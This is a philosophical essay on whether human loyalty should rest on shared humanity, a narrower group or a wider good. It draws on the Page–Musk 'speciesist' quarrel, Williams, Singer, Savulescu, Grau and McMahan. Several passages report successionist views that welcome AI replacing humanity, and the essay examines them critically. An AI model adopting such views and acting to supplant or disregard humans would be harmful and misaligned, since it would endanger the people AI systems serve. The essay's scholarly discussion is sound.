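# What human loyalty should rest on: shared humanity, a narrower group, or a wider good

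## The question and the distinctions it needs

Most people put human beings first. They would carry a child out of a burning house before a dog, and they would think it odd to have to explain why. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies this preference. Some hold that being human is reason enough to put humans first. Critics reply that this is tribal loyalty on a larger scale, with no better justification than loyalty to a people, a nation or a faith. Others think that a person's final loyalty should be not to humanity but to the good of all conscious beings, or to some worthy end for the universe, which humans might serve or obstruct.

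In ordinary life these views mostly lead to the same conduct, which is one reason people seldom have to choose between them. They lead to different answers in an argument that two technology executives had about a decade ago.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had been friends for years when they fell out over artificial intelligence at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, California. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report for which two of the guests gave interviews, dates the party to July 2015. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer (Isaacson, 2023), places the quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party. In both accounts, Page called Musk a "speciesist" (the spelling varies), meaning someone biased in favour of his own species.

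The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, gives the fullest account of Page's position in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. In Metz and colleagues' account, Page expected humans to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won.

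Musk gave two reasons for defending the survival of humanity. He first said, in Isaacson's account, that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that people should not let it go out. When Page asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable, Musk answered that he was simply "pro-human" and liked humanity. Page's question is an objection only to the first reason, though the two sound alike.

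Musk has since given a starker account. In 2026 he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to The Indian Express in *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. In Tegmark's account, Page is confident that things will turn out well, which is different from not minding if everyone dies. None of these accounts is Page's own, and Musk's warrants some caution because portraying Page as callous helps his case. He was suing OpenAI, a laboratory that he says he helped to found as a counterweight to Google. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that OpenAI's side maintains the suit is an attempt to squash a competitor.

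### The terms

Page objected to a form of partiality. Partiality means giving some beings' interests more weight than the equal interests of others because of their relation to oneself. A father is partial when he buys shoes for his own daughter but not for a stranger's daughter whose shoes are just as worn. Impartiality means giving equal interests equal weight, whoever has them, as a triage nurse does when she treats the worst injury first even though her brother is waiting with a sprained wrist.

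Loyalty is a lasting attachment to a particular person, group or cause, one that a person does not give up merely because a better one appears. A supporter who stays with the town's football club after it drops a division is loyal. Loyalty usually brings partiality with it, but a person can be partial without being loyal, as when a tourist helps a stranded compatriot before the other stranded travellers and never thinks of him again.

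Speciesism is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. Someone who would pay to spare a human stranger a toothache, but not to spare a dog the same pain, is a speciesist if her reason is that the dog is a dog. She is not a speciesist if her reason is that the stranger will miss work. The term began as an accusation. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* quotes Peter Singer, the philosopher who made the charge famous, defining speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" and explaining that he wanted the parallel with racism and sexism. Shelly Kagan, another moral philosopher, defines it as the view that the interests of one's own species count more, and denies that it has to be a prejudice.

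Kagan's test for prejudice is whether a person accepts evidence on one subject that she would think inadequate on any other. Racists fail this test because they cling to factual claims about intelligence or character that fall far short of their own standards of proof. A person passes if she finds it intuitively right that humans count more and also gives weight to moral intuitions on other subjects.

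The paper reaches Kagan's conclusion by another route. It lists philosophers on both sides of the question and argues that people who regard each other as equals in reasoning, knowledge and sincerity cannot consistently call each other prejudiced. Its account of prejudice is doubtful. The paper presents irrationality, disregard of evidence and bad intent as together enough to make a belief prejudiced, but its argument works only if a belief cannot be prejudiced without them. A critic can deny this, because a bias absorbed in childhood still looks like prejudice even when someone defends it in good faith and with great learning. As the paper itself stresses, clearing speciesists of prejudice would not show that speciesism is true. The neutral definition has the advantage that both sides can use it while they argue.

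Personism is the view that moral standing depends on capacities such as sentience or rationality, not on being human. A woman who takes an injured cat to the vet because it is in pain, and who would do the same for any creature in pain, is reasoning like a personist. Page also reasoned like one when he asked why a conscious machine should be worth less. Personism leaves open whom a person may put first among those who have moral standing, so a personist can still favour her own children.

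An impersonal good makes a world better in itself, not better for a particular person or group. Someone who hopes that the paintings in a sealed cave will last, though nobody will ever go in, is hoping for an impersonal good. Many philosophers would say the same of someone who hopes that there will be more happy people in the next century, since it is hard to see how coming into existence could leave a person better off than before.

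Finally, a telos is a purpose towards which something is directed. Tegmark defines teleology as explaining things by their goals or purposes rather than by their causes. A corkscrew is easy to explain this way because somebody made it to draw corks. Anyone who proposes a telos for the universe must either posit a maker or explain how there can be a purpose without one.

### What the loyalty is to

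People value some things for a property that other things could also have. A cook values her knife because it is sharp, and she would have no reason to keep it if she found a sharper one at the same price. People value other things as the particular things they are. A mother may admire her son's kindness, but she would not exchange him for a kinder boy. If she would, one might doubt that she loved him rather than his kindness. Attachment to a people is normally like the mother's love. Those who fight to keep Welsh alive value that particular language, and they don't do so because they compared it with others and judged it the best.

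A person can take either attitude toward humanity. She might care about human beings as the cook cares about her knife, because they are conscious, or rational, or capable of love and science. Some other being might have more of all these qualities. Or she might care about this particular species, with its history, to which she belongs.

A concrete choice makes it easier to compare the candidates for a person's final loyalty. Suppose a woman without close family is writing her will. She could leave her money to the town where she grew up, or to her church. Both are tribes, in the broad sense of any group narrower than humanity that claims its members' loyalty. She could leave it to the people who need it most, in any country. Or she could try to do the most good, whether or not it benefits humans, and she might then decide that the money would do more good helping caged hens than going to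 any human charity.

She could also make a stranger bequest and fund a project to seed lifeless planets with microbes, because she thinks that life ought to spread. Like the gift to the hens, this goes beyond humanity in the name of a wider good, but it does so for a different reason. The gift to the hens would improve the lives of animals that can suffer. Microbes feel nothing, so the project would improve no one's welfare and would only serve an end that she thinks the universe should reach. "A wider good" can therefore mean the welfare of all conscious beings or an end for the universe. A galaxy of brilliant machines without any inner experience would have no value in the first sense, but it might have great value in the second.

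Both ideas appear among people who would welcome artificial minds replacing humanity, a position now known as successionism. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Dan Faggella, who organises meetings on the subject, speaks of a flame of consciousness that AI might carry further than humans can. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a movement for faster AI development, speaks of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Verdon's hope could come true even if nothing in the universe were still conscious.

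Page is hard to place. In Isaacson's version, he appeals to the value of consciousness, whatever it is made of. But Tegmark recalls that over dinner earlier the same evening, the two discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, and Page thought the question a red herring. It would surely matter to someone concerned with the welfare of conscious beings, unless he took the answer for granted. Perhaps Page meant only that the question was irrelevant to what they were discussing. Or perhaps what mattered to him was the spread of intelligent life, whether or not it felt anything.

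### Direct and derivative loyalty

Loyalty to humans is direct when it comes from valuing humans themselves, and derivative when it comes from valuing something they have, such as consciousness or intelligence.

The difference can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a village fiddler left behind a handwritten book of songs. His granddaughter treasures it because it was his, and a music historian treasures it because the songs are good and exist nowhere else. Both would keep the book dry, insure it, and go back for it in a fire, so an observer couldn't tell their attachments apart. Once the historian has published a clean edition with the fiddler's mistakes corrected, she would save something else in a fire, while the granddaughter would still go back for the book.

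According to Isaacson, Musk told a visitor to his rocket factory that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation struck the Earth. Someone who loves humanity and someone who loves consciousness can both support this plan, because an asteroid that kills every human being also destroys the only advanced consciousness that anyone knows of. They could disagree if there were digital minds of the kind Page describes. If the machines would carry consciousness as well as humans do, a person whose loyalty to humanity is derivative, because it rests on the consciousness humans carry, has no reason to mind whether humans or machines survive. If the machines would carry it better, she has some reason to prefer them. A person who is directly loyal to humanity may accept everything Page claims for the machines and still want humanity to live.

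Even if another kind of being carried consciousness better than humans do, that alone would not be a reason to get rid of humans. A universe with two kinds of conscious being may well be better than a universe with one. Derivative loyalty gives a reason to side against humans only where the two kinds compete for something both need, or where one stands in the other's way. It therefore matters that the future Page described, according to Metz and colleagues, was a competition for resources. It also matters what the people alive at the time would lose, since their consciousness counts on any view that values consciousness.

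Derivative reasons for valuing humans can seem to keep them safe when they don't. Musk told Isaacson that he wanted to build an AI that cared about understanding the universe, and that it would probably preserve humanity "because we are an interesting part of the universe". An AI with that motive would value humans much as the historian values the songbook. It would have a reason to keep them only while they were interesting enough to justify the space they took up.

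### Permission, duty and superior worth

The claim that people may favour humans is weaker than the claim that they must, and neither means that humans are worth more. A man with a spare concert ticket may give it to his friend, but he does nothing wrong if he gives it to a colleague instead, so he has permission to favour his friend but no duty to. A defence lawyer must put her client's interests ahead of other people's, but she need not think her client is a more valuable human being. An examiner who is convinced that one candidate is a better person than another is still not permitted to raise that candidate's mark. A duty to favour someone implies permission to do so, but otherwise each claim needs its own argument.

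Musk's "pro-human" commits him only to the view that humans are permitted to favour humanity. Page, as Tegmark explains it, accused Musk of treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon and not carbon, which is a charge about worth. On this reading both men could have been right, because a digital mind might be in no way inferior and a human being might still be entitled to take humanity's side. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in roughly this way, as a matter of whose side people are on.

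The claims also differ in whom they bind. If belonging to a kind permits favouring it, then digital minds could favour one another with equal right, provided they formed a kind, and in a conflict with humanity perhaps neither side would simply be in the wrong. If human beings really are worth more, then everyone, including any digital minds, has reason to put them first. Defenders of humanity sometimes begin with the first claim, which is more modest, and end up relying on the second.

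None of the three claims cancels duties to other beings. As Singer and Kagan define it, speciesism concerns interests that are otherwise alike, and it leaves open how strong the preference is. Suppose someone gives human pain twice the weight of animal pain. Given a choice between stopping five units of pain in a human and five in a pig, she helps the human. If the pig's pain is fifty units, she helps the pig, because the human's five units count as only ten. Much of what people do to animals sacrifices a large animal interest for a small human one, as when farmers keep pigs in crates for life to make bacon cheaper, and a two-to-one preference does not come close to excusing it. A father may feed his own daughter before the child next door, but he may not take the other child's dinner to do it, because duties not to harm differ from choices about whom to help first.

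## Loyalty to humanity as our own kind

When Page pressed him, Musk said that he was pro-human and gave no further reason. Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher who died in 2003, thought that people have every right to be pro-human without giving a further reason. He argued for this in *The Human Prejudice* (2008), a lecture from his last years. The title is his opponents' name for the attitude he was defending.

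Williams says that people who put humans first need only mean that humans matter more to them, not that humans rank highest in some cosmic order, which he did not believe exists. That answers critics who take the preference as a claim of superiority, but others complain that it doesn't give a reason for the preference. If people can defend it only by saying "she's human" or "she's one of us", they seem no better off than a racist who says "he's white", and the natural reply to the racist is to ask what that has to do with it.

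### "She's human" as a reason

When a fire brigade hears that there are human beings in a burning building, it sends as many engines as it can, without first asking how intelligent they are or what plans they have for the future. People also speak of human rights, meaning rights that someone has because she is human. In cases like these, Williams points out, people already give "it's a human being" as a reason, and others accept it, usually without looking for a further one.

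Williams doubts that many racists have used race in this way. Among people who thought as they did, they discriminated without explaining themselves. When somebody demanded an explanation, or they had doubts of their own, "he's black" was not enough, so they said that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Sexists said the same of women. If true, such claims would at least have been relevant to who should have a job or a vote. But they were false, and Williams thinks they were rationalisations, which people held because they propped up the system of discrimination.

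People who favour humans do so openly and seldom back up the preference with further claims. They could say that only humans have literature, or a technology that each generation improves, and unlike the racist's claims these would be true. But such facts seem to have little to do with most of what people do. A man who eats lamb but would never eat a human being does not make that distinction because sheep lack literature. A farmer can spray his crop without believing that it is simply better for people to flourish than for insects to flourish. Williams finds the spread and variety of insects as amazing as anything evolution has produced.

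Williams admits that none of this proves the preference free of prejudice. A critic may say that a prejudice must go very deep if people cannot think of an excuse for it, and that people profess it so freely because no victim can challenge them. Williams grants that it matters that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves and other animals never will. But he thinks this also distinguishes the preference from racism. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how white people should treat them is already prejudiced, whereas the only question there can be about animals is how humans should treat them.

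Williams then asks what personists would put in place of "it's a human being", taking Peter Singer as his example. Singer attributes the greater wrong of killing a human being to capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Singer approvingly cites the philosopher Michael Tooley's definition of persons as beings that can see themselves as continuing over time. A personist who uses this definition has to check each individual separately. A newborn baby doesn't meet it, and an embryo's potential to meet it one day doesn't count. Someone with severe dementia no longer meets it and is, in Tooley's terms, an ex-person.

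Williams can reject personism without accepting the opposite extreme, that an embryo has a full right to life because it belongs to the species. He says an embryo is human but not yet a human being. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who remarked that a man promised a chicken dinner could complain if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

A personist needs to explain why rationality and self-awareness should count when being human does not. She might answer that people value these capacities, but people value human beings too. Or she might answer that it is simply better for the world to contain rational and self-aware beings. Williams thinks this brings back the cosmic ranking, with reason in the place humanity once held. If she has no other answer, her preference for these capacities rests on what people care about, just as the preference for humans does.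 She then cannot demand further justification for the preference for humans.

As a utilitarian, Singer has another answer, that suffering is what ultimately matters and that persons can suffer in special ways. Williams replies by attacking the ideal of a perfectly impartial observer. Unless that attack succeeds, he has not shown that personism and the preference for humans are equally justified.

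### Wiser visitors

Animals cannot argue with human beings, so Williams imagines visitors from another planet who can. They are intelligent, have the technology to get here, and live together by rules they understand. Some cases are easy. If the visitors propose to eat people, he thinks it would be crazy to debate whether they have the right, even if they are as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above cows. People would defend themselves. The case is also fairly easy if the visitors have come only to help, in ways that people can recognise as help.

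He is less sure what to say about visitors who are both kind and disgusting. Their faces crawl with what look like worms, and they would like to live closely with humans. Philosophers might point out that kindness, unlike ugliness, matters morally. But suppose that the visitors also want, without aggression, to make the world more disgusting by human standards, and that people never get used to them.

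Williams builds his argument on a version in which the visitors are benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking. They have been much better than humans at running peaceful societies. Experience has taught them that too much self-assertion by a species, or too much independence for its cultures, leads to instability and destruction. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, as far as peace requires, of some of their cultural and other peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, while others would resist under banners such as "Defend humanity". Williams asks whether the opponents of speciesism would want everyone to join the visitors on principle, and not just because resistance was hopeless.

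Williams argues that the banner in the story would make an ethical appeal, which even people who disagreed with it would understand. He compares the resisters to Basque separatists. "Basque" is not an ethical concept, but loyalty to one's people is, and so is loyalty to one's species. He concludes that people already have the concept of loyalty to their species but seldom put it into words, because no other animal can appeal to its own species in reply. In his view, the fire brigade also acts from this loyalty, which is why nobody checks the capacities of the people inside.

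He does not think the story shows that the resisters would be right. People can argue about the merits of any group loyalty, and he says that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular ways of treating animals. If the collaborators appeal to principles that any rational being could share, those principles might support only a non-aggression pact, with the two species keeping their distance. But if the two are to live together, the shared principles may not protect human peculiarities even as a matter of toleration, because the visitors know from long experience that tolerating them causes injustice. On these assumptions, the collaborators are right.

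Suppose the visitors, who are fair-minded and know human history well, conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until humans are gone. Williams does not say they would conclude this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But if the collaborators were reluctant to agree, he does not see how they could be sure they weren't giving in to one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, he thinks, the only question left is which side you are on.

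Singer answered Williams directly. Grau (2016), who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes the answer and admires its candour. Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that were the case, he says, the right and courageous thing would be to ignore tribal instincts and join "the side that does what is right".

Singer assumes in his answer that loyalty has no bearing on what is right. Most people think it sometimes does. They think a man who can save either his brother or two strangers from drowning does nothing wrong if he saves his brother. Williams thinks loyalty to humanity could also bear on what is right, and Singer does not. Each man's verdict on the visitors follows from his position on this question, so neither can use his verdict to settle the disagreement.

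The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied to Williams at length in *What Do We Owe the Gods?* (2010), a chapter on the moral status of enhanced humans and their successors. He says that people could resist the visitors out of self-interest, even if they had a moral duty not to. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone who rejects the human prejudice could resist on moral grounds. The objection is fair, but personists have a better reply than Savulescu's.

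The wish to resist the visitors is poor evidence of a separate loyalty to the species, because people would object to human managers on the same grounds. If a wise and gentle foreign government proposed to rid the Welsh, painlessly, of their language and customs because small nations cause trouble, most people would side with the Welsh. They would object that nobody may remake grown people against their will, and a personist can make the same objection to the visitors. Better evidence would come from a case in which the visitors wronged nobody. Suppose they asked permission, and over several generations everyone freely accepted the treatment, until nothing recognisably human remained. Someone who would still campaign against it, though no one's rights were at stake, does seem to be moved by loyalty to humanity.

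### Racism without excuses

Grau quotes Savulescu's objections to the contrast between racism and favouring humans. Savulescu says it is only a contingent fact that racists rationalise their views. They could stop making excuses and treat race as a basic reason, as Williams treats being human. People who favour humans could likewise start giving bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how people have actually reasoned, not how they must, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one.

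Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's point limits what the contrast can show. A landlord might agree that black tenants are as honest and solvent as white ones, but still turn them away because they aren't his people. He would believe nothing false about them and offer no rationalisation, but his conduct would be no better for it. So a preference does not become acceptable because the people who hold it make no excuses.

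Whether favouring humans resembles racism in a way that matters depends on what makes racism wrong. If the wrong lies mainly in the lies racists tell, people who favour humans have less to answer for, though some who eat fish have claimed that fish feel no pain. But the landlord tells no lies, and on a view like Singer's he does wrong by giving his applicants' interests less weight for a reason unrelated to those interests. Someone who discounts a pig's pain because it is a pig's may be doing the same, and Williams's history of racist excuses doesn't answer that objection.

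The story of the visitors makes it harder to maintain the contrast between racism and the preference for humans. Williams first separates the two, then explains the preference by comparing it with loyalty to an ethnic group. But some racists also appeal to loyalty. A man who says that white people should stick together need not claim that they are cleverer, and everyone understands what he is appealing to. If the resisters' case is stronger because their appeal makes sense, so is his.

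Racism still involves one wrong that mistreating a pig does not. The landlord's applicants can tell him that he is wronging them, and they have as much claim as he has to a say in how their town is run, so he wrongs them further by refusing to listen. Nobody can wrong a pig in this way, because a pig could never have had a say. This difference does not make the pig's pain less important, and being unable to complain makes the pig, if anything, easier to wrong.

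### Do people care about humans or about persons?

Savulescu also doubts that people care about human beings as such, even if they think they do. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, change the story of the fire so that the people in the building are permanently unconscious, which makes it much less plausible that the brigade should send everything it has. And if a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, they think she must save the alien. They conclude that personhood explains the intuition in Williams's example. Savulescu adds, in a passage that Grau quotes, that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a permanent vegetative state.

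Grau answers that disconnecting a tube does not obviously show that the doctors place no value on the patient's life. He also cites the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that people don't eat their dead. A corpse has no capacities, but people still treat it as the body of a human being. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher on the personist side, concedes that his view has trouble justifying such practices. He asks whether they are evidence against the theory or the theory is a reason to change them.

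The unconscious patients make a poor test because being rescued would do them so little good. A rescuer might leave them until last for that reason alone and still think that they count as much as anyone. A better test is a fire in a home for people with advanced dementia. Many of the residents are not persons on Tooley's definition, but they can enjoy a visit or a song, and smoke and flames would terrify them. A fire brigade would not send fewer engines on hearing who was inside, but it would send fewer to a kennel, although dogs feel terror too and have owners who love them. Williams's account therefore seems a better description of how people respond than the personist's, but that leaves McMahan's question open.

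Personists also struggle to explain why human beings should count equally. Grau quotes Savulescu as admitting that, on a version of personism in which moral status rises with a being's capacities, cleverer people have more of a right to live. A personist can avoid this by giving everyone above some threshold the same standing, but some human beings will fall below any threshold that excludes pigs. Kieran Setiya's article *Humanism* (2019) defends the moral importance of being human partly on the ground that it respects the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities. This does more than show that a preference for human beings makes sense, because anyone who is sure that such people are the equals of everyone else has a reason to doubt theories that deny it. She still has to explain, however, why animals with similar capacities should count for less.

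### The geneticist's concept and the everyday one

Savulescu's most frequent complaint is that species is arbitrary. Grau counts at least six places where he makes it. In Savulescu's account, being human only means being able to interbreed with certain creatures or having certain chromosomes, and such facts have no moral significance in themselves. He says that nobody who claims human beings have value has chromosomes in mind.

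Grau accepts the last remark and uses it against him. People had the idea of a fellow human being long before anyone knew about genes, and Grau argues that this everyday idea is the one that matters morally. He takes the point from Diamond and from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that our conception of humankind grows out of the ways people respond to one another. This conception is what philosophers call a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is another, since calling a punishment cruel both describes and condemns it. Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, also defends Williams against Savulescu, and according to Grau she too denies that Williams had a purely biological concept in mind.

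Savulescu has a thought experiment that tests this reply. Suppose people discover that half of humankind has a chemistry based on silicon rather than carbon, though the two halves have always lived side by side. He expects that nobody would be much bothered, and he infers that species membership cannot be what people care about. Grau agrees about the reaction but thinks it shows only that the scientific notion of species has no moral importance, since both halves would still be human in the everyday sense.

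Both men's readings fit the case as it stands. When a woman learns that her husband of thirty years is made of silicon, he is still as clever and self-aware as before, and he has still lived a human life beside her. Either fact could explain why she goes on treating him as she did. To tell the readings apart, one has to imagine the case first without his capacities and then without the shared life.

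Suppose that her mother-in-law, also silicon, has advanced dementia. The family would surely go on visiting her, and they would be outraged if a nurse said that she had turned out not to be one of us. They cannot be responding to her chemistry, or to the capacities of a person, which she has lost. Now suppose that silicon beings with all the capacities of the hidden half land tomorrow from somewhere else. For a personist nothing important has changed, but many people would probably see the newcomers as strangers to whom they owed decent treatment, not yet as their own kind. Both cases favour Grau, although a personist may reply to the second that people are often wary of strangers and that the feeling proves nothing.

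The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell, who also sympathises with Williams, describes the silicon half differently from Grau. She takes a species, in the everyday sense, to be a population with a common genetic heritage, physiology and way of behaving. The silicon half would lack at least the first two, so she thinks people would be accepting a second species as persons. Grau mentions this in a note and says that little of substance depends on the difference.

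More depends on it than he allows. If Chappell is right, people would give full moral standing to members of another species without hesitation, and loyalty to their own species would play no part. If Grau is right, that loyalty covers the silicon half, but only because it is loyalty to those who share a human life, not to a species in the biologist's sense. Visitors from space might come to share a human life too, if they stayed long enough and people grew used to them. Williams points out that his visitors and humans could never merge by interbreeding, but on Grau's account the loyalty might extend to the visitors without that.

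The everyday concept has disadvantages of its own. If "human being" already means, in part, someone who counts, then a person who says "she's human, so she counts" is repeating herself and has hardly given a reason. Some people have also applied the everyday concept more narrowly than others. Many slave owners did not see the people they owned as fully human, and a biologist could have told them that they were wrong. Grau can reply that people correct thick concepts from within, as when they came to see that flogging sailors was cruel. That seems right, but they do it by attending to something the concept had led them to overlook, such as how much the sailor suffers. Critics of speciesism ask people to do the same for animals.

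### From a coherent loyalty to a justified one

Even if Williams is right that people already have a concept of loyalty to their species, and that it makes sense, it doesn't follow that they ought to act on it. In some societies, a man whose sister has disgraced the family feels bound to kill her. Family honour is a coherent ethical concept, which those who live by it understand without having to spell it out, and it explains much of what they do, but it is a terrible reason for killing someone. So a concept can pass every test that Williams sets for loyalty to one's species even if people would be better off without it.

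Williams knew this, so he left room for argument about the merits of any group loyalty. But he did answer the charge that "she's human" could not be a reason at all. Grau claims no more than this for Williams. Grau argues that being human can be one moral consideration among others, but does not try to say when it counts or how much. He also allows that an animal could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to a human being's, or higher. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, likewise holds that critics have misunderstood Williams's essay.

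Williams would also object that if no human value can be justified from outside human life, it seems unfair to demand such a justification for loyalty to humanity alone. But some human values may still have more support from our other values than others do. People who turned against honour killing weighed family honour against other things they cared about, such as the sister's life, and found that honour could not justify the killing. Loyalty to humanity has to be weighed in the same way against other things we care about, including animals.

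In his teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger argues that "because humans create complex cultures" is a reason for giving human lives special value in a way that "because they are human" is not. Someone who gives the first reason has to apply it to other animals as well, and give more weight to those that have culture. Williams would reply that the love of culture is itself a human preference. That may be so, but a person with this preference would have to value whales more if she learned that their traditions were richer than she had thought. Nothing she learned about whales could make "because they are human" a reason to value whales more.

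Hettinger also asks why partiality should need no justification, since it departs from equal treatment. Williams would presumably deny that people start from a presumption of equality between species, and each side could then claim that the other has the burden of proof. It seems reasonable to accept a loyalty without further defence as long as it harms nobody else. Nobody has to justify cheering for the human chess player against the computer. But the preference for humans often does animals great harm, and someone who seriously harms another creature owes it a reason, even if it cannot ask for one.

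McMahan, who was once Williams's doctoral student, presses this point in the memoir *Bernard Williams*. He reads Williams's essay as a defence of killing and eating animals and calls it a profound disappointment. Williams may not have meant to defend that much, but the objection is a good one. A special relationship gives a person stronger reasons to help someone, but it doesn't weaken their reasons not to harm everyone else. A father, for example, may not take another child's dinner to feed his own. If loyalty to humanity works in the same way, it permits people to rescue a human before a dog, but it doesn't excuse slaughtering animals for food.

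McMahan adds that relationships differ greatly in how much partiality they justify. Being someone's parent justifies a great deal, but he thinks being a fellow citizen justifies very little when one individual helps another. Williams never says how much partiality being a fellow human justifies, while McMahan places it among the weakest relationships, alongside belonging to the same race.

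## Whether being human together is a relationship that justifies partiality

In his ranking, McMahan assumes that some relationships justify partiality and others don't. Philosophers agree on many examples, such as parenthood and friendship, but not on why these relationships justify partiality. The explanation affects whether shared humanity justifies it too, because two human strangers have very little of what friends have.

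### From friends to strangers

Suppose a woman spends Saturday with a friend in hospital, although a man in the next ward has no visitors and would appreciate the company more. Nearly everyone thinks she may do this. Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, compares the main explanations. On the projects view, her reasons come from the friend's place in what she is doing with her life. On the relationships view, which Samuel Scheffler and Niko Kolodny defend, they come from the friendship itself, which has final value (value for its own sake) and gives the two friends reasons that outsiders lack. Keller prefers the individuals view, on which the reason is the friend herself, who matters in her own right, and the friendship only explains why this particular woman should respond to her.

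In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, Scheffler (2004) accepts that projects and relationships can both justify partiality, but he sees an important asymmetry between them. A woman who tires of her garden and lets it go wrongs nobody, but if she tires of her friend and stops answering the phone, the friend has a complaint. The relationships view explains this complaint better, but it can make visiting a friend in hospital sound cold, because a patient would rather hear that her visitor came for her than for the sake of their friendship. Keller's view avoids this problem by making the friend herself the reason for the visit. But a stranger in the next ward also matters in his own right, so Keller still needs the friendship to explain why the woman may visit her friend and not him.

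Suppose she knows only that someone is human. On the projects view, she has a reason to favour him only if humanity is one of her projects. An aid worker who has spent thirty years fighting famine may have such a reason, but someone who has spent thirty years protecting whales has the same sort of reason to favour whales. On Keller's view the stranger matters, but so would an equally thoughtful visitor from another planet, so she must have a closer connection to the stranger than to the visitor to justify favouring him. Both Keller and Scheffler therefore need a relationship between human strangers. The philosopher Richard Arneson, writing about wider affiliations in general, says it is at least unclear which of them create duties of partiality.

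The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks even strangers can have a valuable relationship, which he calls mutual recognition and describes as "much less personal than friendship" (quoted in Vandieken 2022). People have this relationship when they refrain from lying to or exploiting one another because doing so is wrong. Scheffler doubts that such a relationship can explain why morality binds us. Even if it can, we could also have it with a visitor from space who kept her promises and expected us to keep ours, so it would not justify favouring human beings.

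### What two human beings have in common

McMahan accepts that relationships can give people agent-relative reasons, which are reasons that refer back to the person who has them. For example, I have a reason to save my child that a stranger does not share. But he doubts that belonging to the same species is a relationship of this kind. In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) points out that some relationships justify no partiality at all. Nobody thinks a man and a slug have reason to favor each other because both are animals, and most liberals now think race is a pernicious basis for partiality.

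McMahan asks what sharing a species consists in, to find out whether it is a relationship that justifies partiality. It isn't close or personal, as parenthood is. It doesn't consist in shared values, as belonging to a culture does, because some people have such severe cognitive disabilities that they can no more share our values than animals can. That leaves only biological facts, which Savulescu also thinks have no moral significance in themselves. McMahan compares them with the facts people use to sort one another into races.

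He adds that even a genuine bond between humans would justify less than its defenders hope. If Martians with a sense of right and wrong came to Earth, the bond would give them no reason to treat a human with the mental capacities of a dog better than a dog, because they would not be part of it. They might still have an indirect reason to do so, out of respect for the rest of us, as a guest has a reason to be kind to his host's cat.

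Defenders of the bond reply, as Grau does to Savulescu, that human beings have more in common than biology. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall, whom McMahan quotes, says we see other human beings as fellow creatures who share a common life with us, including language and culture. He includes infants who will one day share that life and old people who once did. He also includes people whom illness or injury keeps out of it, because either could happen to any of us.

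McMahan replies that some animals take a larger part in the common life than some human beings can. The philosopher George Pitcher wrote a memoir about two dogs that he and his partner took in and came to regard as surrogate children, and his friends all knew the dogs. Guide dogs do skilled work among people every day. Animals are also vulnerable to pain, fear and death. And if misfortunes count for more when they could have happened to me, then people with an inherited disease I could never have had, such as sickle-cell anaemia in McMahan's example, would have a weaker claim on me than people with one I might have had, which is plainly wrong.

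Mutual understanding might also justify partiality towards humans. A traveller who doesn't know a word of the local language can usually tell whether the people around her are grieving or joking, but she couldn't do the same with octopuses. However, people understand some human beings much better than others. McMahan mentions severe psychopaths, who may reason well but have almost no capacity for emotional closeness, and many owners find their dogs easier to understand. If understanding justified partiality, it would justify favouring neighbours over foreigners before it justified favouring humans over other species.

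None of these features is shared by all humans and only humans, but a relationship can matter without such a feature. Meals, quarrels, jokes and borrowed money hold a family together. An uncle in a coma is still one of the family, even though he takes part in none of this and the dog and the lodger take part in some of it. Birth or marriage made him a member, and what families do for one another explains why membership matters. Scanlon may have something similar in mind when he says that being "of human born" is a strong reason to give someone the same status as other humans. Being born human would then make someone a member, and the life humans have made together would explain why membership matters.

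This is probably the best reply to McMahan, and his own comparison with race supports it. *On Racial Kinship* defends the solidarity that many African Americans feel with one another against the legal scholar Randall Kennedy, who thinks it largely irrational and sometimes immoral. If this solidarity is justified, the reason can't be genes for skin colour. A better reason is that other people enslaved and excluded black Americans, who endured this partly by helping one another. A history that happens to follow racial lines may therefore justify partiality even though race as a biological fact does not, and the same could be true of species. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, likewise argues that there are more plausible ways for species to matter than McMahan allows.

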